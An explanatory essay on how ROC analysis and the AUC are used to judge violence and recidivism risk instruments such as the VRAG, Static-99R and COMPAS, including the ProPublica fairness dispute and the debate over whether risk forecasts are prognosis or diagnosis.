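Douglas Mossman, a forensic psychiatrist, partly shared the critics' dislike of splitting scores. He recommended ROC analysis because researchers were judging graded assessments by a single yes-or-no split. He argued that ROC analysis avoided the problem that critics now blame on it, and psychologists who develop risk instruments have since extended his defence.

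### The tables that came first

In the early 1990s, most studies of violence prediction treated a clinician's assessment as a yes or a no and reported the results in a two-by-two table. Hart, Webster and Menzies (1993), in *Note on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, showed how easily readers could misunderstand such tables. Two major reviews had reported rates of "false positive" errors but defined the term differently. John Monahan, in a 1981 monograph, meant the share of people predicted to be violent who were not, while Randy Otto, in a later review, meant the share of non-violent people whom clinicians had predicted to be violent. With a VRAG cut-off at category 7, 48 men are wrongly predicted to be violent. They make up 80% of the 60 men predicted to be violent, which is the error rate by Monahan's definition, and 14% of the 338 non-violent men, which is the rate by Otto's.

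Hart and colleagues cautioned researchers against two-by-two tables, but advised those who still used them to say what they meant by a false positive, relate the number of errors to the base rate, and publish the raw counts. They also recommended reporting the PPV, the NPV and a measure of overall accuracy that corrects for chance. They thought the probability that a prediction of violence was wrong, which Monahan's definition gives, was of greatest interest.

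Monahan had concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence over several years among institutionalised people with a mental illness and a violent past. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, recounts that Justice Blackmun relied on this finding in his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle*, where he wrote that psychiatric testimony about a defendant's future dangerousness was wrong two times out of three.

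### Detection and threshold

Mossman (1994), in *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, agreed with Hart and colleagues about publishing the counts but not about the statistics. He argued that a two-by-two table mixes how well a method detects future violence with how much risk a decision-maker requires before acting.

Suppose two hospitals each assessed the 364 British patients with the VRAG. One sets its cut-off at category 7 and reports a sensitivity of 0.46 and a PPV of 0.20, while the other sets it at category 6 and reports a sensitivity of 0.81 and a PPV of 0.15. Someone who saw only these figures could easily think the hospitals had used different instruments.

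The statistics that Hart and colleagues recommended also change with the base rate. Mossman made up an example in which clinicians use two tests to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom will be violent. Test 1 detects 90% of the violent people but wrongly flags 50% of the others. Test 2 detects 50% and wrongly flags 10%. The clinicians give everybody one of the tests, then give the other only to those flagged. Besides the PPV, Mossman calculated two measures of overall accuracy. Kappa is the agreement between prediction and outcome beyond what chance would produce, and phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

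| Order of testing | Test | Base rate among those tested | PPV | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 first | Test 1 | 10% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| | Test 2 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 first | Test 2 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| | Test 1 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Both orders end with 45 violent and 45 non-violent people flagged by both tests. Each test is the same in both orders, and only the group that takes it changes. Phi is higher for Test 2 in the first order and for Test 1 in the second. Kappa is higher for Test 2 in the first order and equal for the two tests in the second.

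The example assumes that each test keeps its sensitivity and specificity in a group that the other has already selected, which may not be true of real tests. But it supports Mossman's main point more strongly than he spelled out. Both tests fit on the same symmetrical ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.82, so they could discriminate equally well and differ only in where someone has set the cut-off. If so, comparing the tests by kappa or phi only ranks their cut-offs.

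### How the curve avoids choosing

Mossman (1995), in *Dangerousness Decisions*, compares a violence assessment to an airport metal detector with a dial. At a low setting the alarm goes off for dental fillings, and at a high setting it misses small guns and knives, so the detector's sensitivity depends on the setting. He then describes an imaginary test, scored from 0 to 100, that clinicians give to 2,200 people, of whom 200 become violent. A cut-off of 40 identifies 195 of the 200, with 1,000 false positives. A cut-off of 50 identifies 168, with 317 false positives, and a cut-off of 60 identifies 100, with 46. The test's AUC is about 0.92 regardless of which cut-off a hospital adopts.

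The curve can include every cut-off because drawing it doesn't require choosing one. For the VRAG data, the curve starts in the bottom left corner of the graph and goes through the 364 men from the highest category to the lowest. It rises by 1/26 of the graph's height for each man with a violent reconviction and moves right by 1/338 of the width for each man without one. Men in the same category are tied, so each category adds a single sloping line. Category 9 takes the curve up 1/26 and right 3/338, category 8 takes it up another 3/26 and right another 9/338, and so on to the top right corner. Every boundary between categories is a possible cut-off, and the curve has a point for each one.

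The same procedure explains why the area equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Each step to the right, for one non-violent man, adds a thin column to the area. The height of the column is the share of violent men who outrank him, with ties counting half. Adding up the columns averages that share over all the non-violent men. Eng (2005), in *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer*, gives an equivalent description of the AUC as the average sensitivity over all possible specificities. For the VRAG that average is 0.77, although the sensitivity at individual cut-offs runs from 0.04 to 1.00. (How much weight such an average should give to each part of the curve is a separate dispute.)

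Because the procedure uses only each man's place in the list, researchers can use the AUC to compare assessments that have nothing in common except that they rank people. In his 1994 reply, Mossman compared a statistical formula with the judgement of nurses. The VRAG's developers had used the formula to sort 618 offenders into six bands, and its AUC for violence over several years was 0.765. The nurses had estimated the chance that each of 149 newly admitted patients would attack someone within a week. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.713, and Mossman concluded that the two methods had very similar accuracies.

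That conclusion is less certain than it appears, because only 26 of the nurses' patients attacked anyone, so a large difference could have gone undetected. The result also depends on the smooth curve that Mossman fitted. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.76 for the formula and 0.67 for the nurses, whose estimates the original researchers had grouped into three levels.

### In what sense the base rate drops out

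In principle, the curve does not depend on the base rate. Suppose every VRAG category had contained twice as many violent men and the same number of non-violent men. The base rate would rise from 7.1% to 13.3%, and the PPV at category 7 would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. The sensitivity would be 24/52, which equals the original 12/26, so the curve and the AUC would not change.

This arithmetic works only if the extra violent men have the same spread of scores as the original ones. In *Violent Recidivism* (1995), Marnie Rice and Grant Harris, two of the VRAG's developers, examined whether that happens in practice when base rates differ, using data on 799 previously violent men. They varied the base rate by using follow-ups of 3.5, 6 and 10 years, since more men reoffend as time passes. They also varied the 10-year rate by changing the definition of violent recidivism and by looking separately at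 a high-risk subgroup. They presented the results as showing that ROC analysis is independent of both the base rate and the cut-off, which they counted as its advantage over other measures. They reported an AUC of 0.76 for the data that Mossman later replotted.

The study is useful because it changed the base rate in several ways that matter in practice. But all the comparisons used the same group of men, so they are weak evidence that an instrument will keep its AUC in another hospital or country. ROC analysis is independent of the base rate in diagnosis, but some critics deny that this is also true for forecasts.

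### A second look at the old studies

Mossman's influential paper, *Assessing Predictions of Violence* (1994), applied ROC analysis to 58 data sets from 44 published studies and found that mental health professionals predicted violence substantially better than chance. Their short-term predictions appeared no more accurate than their long-term ones. Past behaviour alone appeared to predict long-term violence better than clinical judgement, and possibly better than statistical formulas tested on new samples.

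The average AUCs were modest. Mossman later gave them as 0.69 for clinical predictions covering three to seven days and 0.72 for predictions covering one to six months. Individual short-term results varied widely, and Mossman's figures for them correspond to AUCs between about 0.60 and 0.90.

In 2000 he returned to the studies behind Monahan's "one out of three" and calculated AUCs for the four that reported enough data. They were 0.48, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.82, with a weighted average of 0.67. One of the four, by Kozol and colleagues, shows how clinicians can do better than chance even when most of their predictions of violence are wrong. Of the 49 people the clinicians considered dangerous, 35% were violent over five years, compared with 8% of the 386 they considered safe. The rate for the whole group was 11%, so a person the clinicians called dangerous was about three times as likely to be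 violent as someone picked at random.

Mossman derived each of these four AUCs from a single point on the graph, because the original researchers had recorded only whether clinicians recommended release. He reasoned that the clinicians could have graded their patients, and he drew a full curve through each point by assuming that it would be symmetrical. In the study by Kozol and colleagues, the point has a sensitivity of about 0.35 and a specificity of about 0.92. Two straight lines through it enclose an area of 0.64, whereas Mossman's curve gives 0.76. Nearly half of the advantage over chance in Mossman's figure therefore comes from gradations that nobody recorded. The assumption may well be reasonable, and the clinicians in that study do better than chance without it. But the 0.76 is an estimate of what they might have achieved with graded judgements rather than a measurement.

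### Better than chance and still of little use

Mossman never claimed that a good AUC makes an instrument useful. In the same article he imagined using an instrument with an AUC of 0.83, well above the average for real instruments, on 320 psychiatric inpatients, 80 of whom would commit serious violence. He sorted the patients first with one cut-off and then with two.

| | Group | Patients | Violent | Rate |
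|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | High risk | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| | Low risk | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Two cut-offs | High risk | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| | Unclassified | 188 | 49 | 26% |
| | Low risk | 96 | 4 | 4% |

Mossman thought that with one cut-off, clinicians would take much the same precautions with both groups, because few would ignore a 10% risk of serious violence. Two cut-offs separate the high-risk and low-risk groups better but leave 59% of the patients in a middle group whose rate of violence is almost the same as the base rate of 25%. Lowering the "low risk" rate to about 2%, close to the yearly rate that people without a psychiatric diagnosis report, leaves more than 85% of patients unclassified. He expected clinicians to be comfortable planning very different treatment for the two groups only if the AUC were about 0.99. He concluded that existing methods, though better than chance,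 often could not sort patients into groups whose risks differed enough to matter.

This is a severe standard. The two outer groups in Mossman's example include 132 of the 320 patients, and a hospital that could offer intensive follow-up to only 40 people would have good reason to start with the 36 whose risk is 75%. But disagreeing with him about this means arguing about precautions and resources, and the AUC of 0.83 would not support either position.

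Mossman (2013) made the limitation explicit in a later review, *Evaluating Risk Assessments Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*. He described the AUC as a succinct but incomplete description of discrimination. It omits the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and it gives no guidance on how to balance false positives against false negatives. It also cannot establish whether an instrument is accurate enough to be useful in practice. He thought that justifying a clinical practice requires a study of outcomes in context. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, the last of whom wrote the 1981 monograph, likewise leave each institution to set a threshold that makes sense for its situation. The defenders thus accept that somebody has to choose a cut-off before acting on a score, but they claim that measuring how well an instrument discriminates can and should come first.

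### Which statistics do the splitting

The most direct reply to the critics comes from Helmus and Babchishin (2017), two psychologists who study risk scales for sexual offending, one of whom is the lead author of the Static-99R workbook. In *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy*, they argue that because risk is continuous, assessing it is a prognostic task (estimating how likely something is to happen) and not a diagnostic one (deciding whether someone has a condition). They therefore accept statistics that use the whole range of scores, including the AUC. They reject PPV, NPV, the "number needed to detain" and the "number needed to discharge" because these are tools for yes-or-no diagnoses.

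The number needed to detain is the number of people above the cut-off whom the authorities would have to detain to prevent one of them from reoffending. It equals 1 divided by the PPV. For the VRAG at category 7 it is 60/12, or five men for each violent reconviction. Critics of the AUC often recommend these figures because they are easier to relate to a decision, but Helmus and Babchishin argue that these figures, rather than the AUC, dichotomise risk.

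Helmus and Babchishin add that statistics such as the PPV often reveal more about the base rate than about the risk scale. Szmukler and colleagues, who argue the opposite case, held the VRAG's sensitivity and specificity at category 7 constant and calculated a PPV of 0.37 at a base rate of 15%, 0.15 at 5% and 0.03 at 1%. They concluded that the AUC is of little help with a particular patient, since at a base rate of 1% a positive result would be wrong 97 times out of 100. The same figures support Helmus and Babchishin's point, because a statistic that varies more than tenfold while the instrument's discrimination stays the same is a poor measure of the instrument.

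Both conclusions are sound because they concern different questions. Someone choosing between two instruments needs to know which ranks people better, while someone deciding about a patient needs to know how often people like him reoffend, which depends on the base rate. Helmus and Babchishin recognise this second need by treating calibration as a separate part of accuracy. They see promise in comparing the expected and observed numbers of reoffenders, but find no consensus on the best statistic.

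Their strongest objection to the PPV is that it pools categories, giving one figure for everything above the cut-off even when the rates differ. Like the PPV, a table of rates by category estimates outcome from score and depends on the base rate, but it doesn't split the scale in two. So rejecting the PPV is no reason to withhold percentages from a clinician or a court.

### What stays graded and what does not

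Taken literally, the charge that ROC analysis dichotomises the risk score is wrong. The full curve and the overall rate of violence are enough to recover the rate for each category. The slope of the curve between adjacent category boundaries is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common that category is among violent and non-violent people. Across VRAG category 7, the curve rises by 8/26 and moves right by 36/338, so the ratio is 2.9. As Mossman explains, multiplying this ratio by the odds of violence before the assessment gives the odds after it. The odds for the British patients as a whole were 26 to 338, or 0.077, so the odds for category 7 are about 0.22. This is a probability of 18.2%, the same as the observed rate.

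The AUC alone is not enough for this calculation, because many differently shaped curves have the same area under them. Like any single number, it loses much of the information, but it still reflects how well the instrument ranks category 8 above category 7 and category 6 above category 5, distinctions that a cut-off at 7 discards.

Dichotomising begins when a researcher reports only one point on the curve or uses the curve to pick a cut-off. In the VRAG data, the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest at category 6. A researcher who chooses this as the best cut-off and then reports only "high" and "low" has split the score, however many cut-offs the curve included. Singh warns that sensitivity and specificity assume a single cut-off, which is a poor fit for instruments like the VRAG. Researchers can also calculate an AUC from an already split score, like the 0.66 for the VRAG with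 a cut-off at 7, so readers need to check whether a published AUC describes the full score or a split one.

An ordinary ROC analysis still treats the outcome as a yes or a no. Mossman accepted that violence is often better understood as a hierarchy of behaviours, but he defended the binary outcome because clinicians often have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will be violent if discharged.

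Survival methods analyse how long it takes for an event to happen, so they recover some of the information that a binary outcome discards. Helmus and Babchishin approve of two of them, Cox regression and Harrell's C. Cox regression estimates how much each additional point on a scale raises the rate of reoffending among people who have not yet reoffended. Harrell's C extends the AUC's comparison of pairs to include time. It is the share of usable pairs in which the person who reoffended sooner had the higher score, with tied scores counting half.

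Suppose Adam is reconvicted of violence in month 3 and Brian in month 20, while Carl emigrates in month 12 with no reconviction. A two-year AUC does not compare Adam with Brian, because both count as "yes", and it excludes Carl, because his two-year outcome is unknown. Harrell's C compares Adam with Brian, because Adam was reconvicted first, and Adam with Carl, because Carl was still free of reconviction in month 3. It leaves out only the pair of Brian and Carl, because nobody knows whether Carl would have been reconvicted before month 20.

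In Snowden and colleagues' study, this approach could have used the men who dropped out of the two-year figures after a non-violent reconviction, by counting each man up to the date he dropped out. The usual version assumes that people who leave early are as likely to reoffend as those with similar scores who remain. That is doubtful for men who left because of a new conviction. Harrell's C also ignores the seriousness of the offence, so it counts a scuffle in month 3 as a worse outcome than a near-fatal stabbing in month 20.

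## The objection that ROC analysis treats a forecast as a diagnosis

Some statisticians argue that researchers who use ROC analysis may be asking the wrong question, even if they keep every gradation of the risk score and never choose a cut-off. Their objection is to the direction of the calculation. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC are calculated by starting with people whose outcomes are known and looking back at their scores, whereas a parole board starts with a score and has to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet.

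*Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018), a Royal Statistical Society submission prepared by its Section on Statistics and the Law, criticises arguments about risk instruments that treat the prediction of recidivism as if it were the diagnosis of a disease. It also criticises the claim that risk estimates are too imprecise to use for individuals, which Imrey and Dawid (2015) had already rejected in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*.

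### Reasoning back and reasoning forward

In a diagnosis, the patient already has the disease or does not, and the doctor reasons back from signs to the condition that caused them. The Royal Statistical Society imagines a test that comes out positive for 95% of people with a disease and 5% of healthy people. It treats these percentages as fixed properties of the test, the same for everyone who takes it. The PPV, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, still varies with the base rate. Suppose 10% of men have the disease. Of 1,000 men, 95 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 45 of the 900 without it, so a man who tests positive has a 68% chance of having the disease. If only 1% of women have it, the same calculation gives a woman who tests positive a 16% chance. (The Society printed 17%.) The test's error rates are the same for both sexes, but a doctor has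 to combine the result with the base rate before using it.

A doctor making a prognosis reasons forward from the patient's present state to an event that may or may not occur. Suppose that 95% of patients with a dangerous heart condition die within a year, compared with 5% of patients without it, and that these rates are the same for men and women. Suppose again that 10% of men and 1% of women have the condition. A forecast based on the condition is equally accurate for both sexes. But if we look back from the deaths, 68% of the men who died had the condition, compared with 16% of the women. These percentages are the sensitivities, and they differ only because more men have the condition.

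Reoffending is a future event, so the Society classes recidivism instruments with prognosis. It criticises Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who chose the AUC to defend an instrument partly because the base rate does not affect that measure. The Society replies that this is true only when people with a given outcome have the same spread of scores in every population. That is a sensible requirement for a diagnostic test, but a forecaster wants the rate of reoffending at each score to stay the same. The Society concludes that applying the AUC to a prediction problem is "simply not meaningful".

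Helmus and Babchishin also regard risk assessment as prognosis, yet they recommend the AUC. Regarding risk assessment as prognosis therefore does not by itself settle whether the objection to ROC analysis is right.

### Two prisons with accurate forecasts

Suppose two prisons each release 1,000 people, 30% of whom reoffend, and both use the same instrument to assess risk. In Prison A, half the people have a 10% risk of reoffending and half have a 50% risk. In Prison B, half have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. The instrument estimates each person's risk correctly.

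| | Forecast | People | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison A | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| | 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Prison B | 25% | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| | 35% | 500 | 175 | 325 |

With only two forecasts, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity at the boundary between them. In Prison A, 250 of the 300 reoffenders had the higher forecast and 450 of the 700 others had the lower one, which gives an AUC of (0.83 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.74. In Prison B the AUC is (0.58 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.56. Someone who saw only these two AUCs might conclude that the instrument works well in Prison A and hardly at all in Prison B, although every forecast is correct in both.

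The base rate is 30% in both prisons, so it cannot explain the gap. The AUC is lower in Prison B because the people there are more alike in risk. When the spread of risk differs between two groups, error rates will usually differ too, even if the forecasts capture each person's risk accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this general problem infra-marginality and include the AUC among the statistics it affects.

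The example shows that the AUC depends on the population as well as the instrument, but not that the AUC is meaningless. The 0.56 correctly reflects how rarely the instrument can distinguish a future reoffender in Prison B from anyone else, and a governor who wanted to give intensive supervision to the riskiest half would gain little from using it. The Brier score, which critics of the AUC generally prefer, also gets worse, from 0.17 in Prison A to 0.208 in Prison B. A forecast of 30% for everyone would score 0.21.

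Relying on calibration also has a weakness. An instrument that gave all 1,000 people in Prison A a forecast of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Its AUC would be 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the better instrument. When researchers compare two instruments on the same people, the spread of risk is the same for both, so the AUC can fairly show which one ranks them better. The Royal Statistical Society's objection is much stronger when researchers compare AUCs from different prisons.

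### The COMPAS dispute

The Society's main example was a public argument about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial instrument that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. It converts the answers to 137 questions about things such as age, sex and criminal history, but not race, into a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calls scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High".

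In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests within two years, which it counted as reoffending. The percentages below come from the counts that ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives at a cut-off of 5, which groups "Medium" and "High" scores together.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
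|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or above | 59% | 35% |
| *Looking back from the outcome* | | |
| Scored 5 or above, among those who did not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored below 5, among those who reoffended (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| *Looking forward from the score* | | |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or above (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
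| Reoffended, among those who scored below 5 | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a score of 5 or above, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to have scored low. The size of the disparity depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 8, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a wrong "High" rating.

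Northpointe replied by comparing how often black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases and found support for the company's claim that a score means nearly the same thing for both races. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were similar at every other score.

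The Royal Statistical Society sided with Northpointe. It argued that COMPAS makes forecasts, so the fair comparison is between people with the same score, and that ProPublica had mistakenly analysed the problem as one of diagnosis. The Society gave the false-positive rates as 58% for black defendants and 33% for white defendants. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 58% of all black defendants and 33% of all white defendants scored 5 or above. They put the false-positive rates at 42% and 22%, close to ProPublica's. The Society probably took its figures from the wrong comparison, but its argument does not depend on them.

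Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an error in ProPublica's reoffending rates. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so the reporters could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years. They removed those who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. Without those 998 people, the base rates fall to 43% for black and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The false-positive rates stay at 45% and 23%.

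### Why both comparisons cannot come out equal

When base rates differ, no imperfect instrument can satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness. In ProPublica's original counts, 61% of defendants who scored 5 or above reoffended, compared with 31% of those who scored below 5. Suppose these two rates had been the same for both races, as Northpointe's definition requires at this cut-off.

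Black defendants had an overall reoffending rate of 51%. To produce that rate, about 67 in every 100 would have to score 5 or above, since 67 × 0.61 + 33 × 0.31 ≈ 51. About 26 of those 67 would not reoffend, out of 49 non-reoffenders in all, so the false-positive rate would be 26/49, or 53%. White defendants had an overall reoffending rate of 39%, which would require only 27 in every 100 to score 5 or above. About 10.5 of those 27 would not reoffend, out of 61 non-reoffenders in all, so the false-positive rate would be 17%.

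So if COMPAS had met Northpointe's standard at this cut-off, ProPublica would have found rates of 53% and 17%, a wider gap than the 45% and 23% it did find. The actual gap was narrower because black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants on both sides of the cut-off. Some of that difference in reoffending comes from splitting the scale. White defendants' scores clustered at the low end, so a white defendant in the group below 5 was more likely to have scored 1 or 2 than a black defendant in that group.

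The two standards conflict unless the base rates are equal or the forecasts are perfect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this conflict would limit a human judge in the same way as it limits COMPAS.

### What the error rates can still show

ProPublica defended its approach by saying that judges are Northpointe's customers, and that matters look very different to defendants whom the instrument wrongly classes as future criminals. This is a good reply. A judge cannot use a false-positive rate to decide a case, because no judge can know which defendants would stay out of trouble. But a county choosing a bail policy can estimate afterwards how many people it detained unnecessarily and who they were. If most of them came from one racial group, then most of the harm from unnecessary detention fell on that group, even if every score was accurate.

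Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this point, although they think it hard to call a rule fair if a score of 7 means different things for different races. They argue that officials must look for alternatives when classification errors fall mainly on black defendants. For example, a county might replace money bail with electronic monitoring so that it jails nobody unnecessarily. This remedy changes how the county treats people with high scores, without changing the scores.

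The error rates are much less useful as evidence that an instrument is biased, because they depend on who else is in the sample. Suppose the Broward County police had arrested another 1,000 black people at very low risk, who all scored below 5 and did not reoffend. The false-positive rate for black defendants would fall from 805 out of 1,795 (45%) to 805 out of 2,795 (29%). By ProPublica's measure the instrument would look much fairer, although nobody had been treated any better.

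Equal reoffending rates at each score do not establish fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the problem to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank that ignored income and credit history and scored applicants only by neighbourhood could have perfectly calibrated scores, as long as black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood defaulted equally often. It would still turn away reliable borrowers from minority groups because of where they lived. A court could treat defendants unfairly in the same way by scoring them on coarse information.

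COMPAS forecasts arrests, and the police may arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offences. In that case, a black and a white defendant who both score 7 might have the same chance of arrest but different chances of offending. The Royal Statistical Society relied on Northpointe's comparison of reoffending rates at each score, which used ProPublica's arrest data, so its conclusion that COMPAS is racially unbiased applies to arrests and not necessarily to offending. Bias in arrests would also distort ProPublica's error rates.

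The forward-looking method, which compares reoffending rates among people with the same score, can also reveal unfairness. In ProPublica's data, about 61% of men whom COMPAS rated "High" reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with that rating did. A judge who assumed the rating meant the same for both sexes would overestimate the risk from women. The Society itself noted that this method had identified a bias against women.

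The AUC would not have detected the racial disparity in either direction. ProPublica calculated a related statistic, the share of pairs that COMPAS ranked correctly, and it was 62.3% for black and 62.5% for white defendants. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) explain that such a figure can mislead because it only compares defendants of the same race. They fitted their own risk score to the COMPAS data and obtained similar AUCs of 0.74 for black and 0.70 for white defendants. But in comparisons across race, the score ranked white non-reoffenders as safer than black reoffenders in 81% of pairs, and black non-reoffenders as safer than white reoffenders in only 60%.

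Their method needs no cut-off, so it addresses the suspicion that ProPublica's disparity came from choosing 5 as the cut-off. It does not address the statisticians' objection, because it still starts from the outcome and looks back at the scores. Groups with different risks would show a gap of this kind even if every person's risk had been forecast correctly.

### Which numbers hold in a new population

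The Royal Statistical Society's argument depends on the assumption that, when used in a new population, a diagnostic test keeps the same spread of results among people with the disease, while a forecast, at least ideally, keeps the same outcome rate at each score. Data are needed to show whether recidivism instruments behave this way.

How the populations came to differ matters. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1976 that even for diagnosis, researchers should mainly study how likely a disease is given the symptoms. A hospital that admits people because of their symptoms changes the share of its diseased patients who have those symptoms, but it need not change the chance that someone with the symptoms has the disease. Similarly, when a parole board releases mostly men with low scores, the reoffending rate at each score may stay the same, but the AUC among the released men will probably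 fall because their scores are closer together.

Selecting people by outcome does the reverse, as in ProPublica's error. The 998 surplus defendants were in the data because they had reoffended, so they raised the reoffending rate at every COMPAS score. They could not change the false-positive rate, which counts only people who did not reoffend. They hardly changed the false-negative rate or the ROC curve either because, as Barenstein found, their scores were much like those of other reoffenders. A researcher using this data set without knowing about the error would have been safer with the AUC than with the PPV.

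Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns these ideas into a general theory based on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Age and cholesterol help to cause future heart attacks. A clinic with older patients will see more heart attacks, but a patient of a given age and cholesterol level should have the same risk there as anywhere else, so calibration stays stable while the AUC changes. When a doctor diagnoses a current heart attack from chest pain, the heart attack causes the pain, so the AUC should stay stable while calibration changes.

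Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 studies that had tried out cardiovascular prediction models on new patients. The change in AUC between the original study and the new one varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnosis, and the data did not allow a similar test of calibration. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the sensitivity and specificity of real diagnostic tests vary with the base rate, so the Society's test with fixed percentages is an idealisation too.

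The theory's third possibility is that a predictor doesn't cause the outcome but shares a cause with it. Yellow fingers can help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If a new population has different smoking habits, the AUC and the calibration may both change. Many items in recidivism instruments look more like yellow fingers than like a cause such as cholesterol. Problems at elementary school, for example, add points on the VRAG, but they are probably a sign of lasting traits that also make later violence more likely. If so, the theory gives no reason to expect the reoffending rate at each score to be stable across populations, even though the task is a forecast.

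For Static-99 and its successors, the reoffending rate at a given score has not been stable. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples totalling 8,106 sexual offenders. The instruments distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk men with remarkable consistency across the samples, but the rate of sexual reoffending at any given score varied widely. The Society's ideal forecast would produce nearly the opposite pattern.

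In *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010) illustrate what the variation could mean for one person with an invented Mr X, aged 62, who has a long history of violent rapes and a Static-99 score of 7. Depending on which published figures an evaluator used, his risk of sexual reoffending within five years was anywhere from 9.1% to 39%. This range somewhat overstates the variation between samples, because the lowest figure comes from an adjustment for men over 60, not from another sample. Without it, the estimates run from 17.4%, in a Canadian sample of treated men, to the 39% that the instrument's developers originally published. This difference is still more than twofold and could easily affect whether a court detains someone indefinitely.

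Part of the variation comes from how reoffending was recorded. Sreenivasan and colleagues point out that some Static-99 samples counted new charges and others counted only convictions, which are less common. The original figures came largely from men released in the 1970s, and sexual reoffending has since declined in Canada and the United States. If one country's courts convict half as often as another's, the rate at every score will be lower in that country, but the ranking may hardly change. The AUC can therefore look stable partly because it doesn't measure these differences in rates, which matter to anyone who needs a percentage.

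Real differences between the men probably contribute too. The psychologists Helmus and Thornton note that men with the same Static-99R score can differ in psychological risk factors that the instrument does not measure. A treatment unit that selects men with more of these factors will have a higher reoffending rate at the same score.

The same pattern appeared in a newer study of 7,224 men from 12 routine samples, which are roughly random selections from a correctional system. According to *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, the reoffending rate for men with the median score of 2 varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but the amount by which each extra point multiplied the odds of reoffending did not. Among routine samples, then, Static-99R behaves rather like the Society's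 diagnostic test. An evaluator who knew the local base rate could adjust the odds at every score by about the same factor, much as a doctor adjusts for how common a disease is. The AUC could still vary between samples, because it also depends on how widely the scores are spread, as the two prisons show.

The VRAG has a similar record. In Zurich it ranked men about as well as usual, but its published rates were far off. The Society is right that a decision-maker needs the rate of reoffending given the score, but that rate has transferred less well to new places than the ranking has. A good AUC from another country therefore does not remove the need to check the rate locally.

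Even a local base rate may not be enough when an institution has selected its men for high risk. At a Static-99R score of 2, the predicted five-year rate for men in such groups is more than double the rate for routine samples. The difference shrinks as scores rise, and the Palo Alto University summary describes it as relatively small from a score of 6 upwards. No single adjustment would therefore be right for every score, and the choice of comparison group matters most for men with low and middling scores.

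## The case for reporting results at a stated cut-off

Some forensic psychiatrists find the AUC too abstract to help with decisions about patients. They want researchers to name a cut-off and report how many people above and below it went on to offend. Opponents of dichotomising criticise ROC analysis for the opposite reason, because they suspect that it splits the score into two categories.

### A good AUC and a weak prediction

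Szmukler and colleagues, who wrote mainly for general psychiatry, complained that most studies offered a statistically significant AUC as proof that an instrument predicts violence. A significant AUC shows only that the instrument ranks people better than chance. The VRAG's AUC of 0.77 among the British patients was significant (p < 0.001), yet at category 7 the PPV was 0.20, meaning there were four false positives for every true positive. Raising the cut-off to category 8 increases the PPV to 0.25 but leaves 22 of the 26 violent men below it.

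Serious violence is much rarer outside forensic hospitals. Szmukler and colleagues put the rate at perhaps 1% a year for patients with a psychosis. If the VRAG kept its sensitivity and specificity among 1,000 such patients, about 145 would score in category 7 or above, and about 5 of those would be seriously violent. If a clinic imposed compulsory treatment on all 145, about 140 would not have been seriously violent without it. The PPV would be 0.03, although the AUC would still be 0.77.

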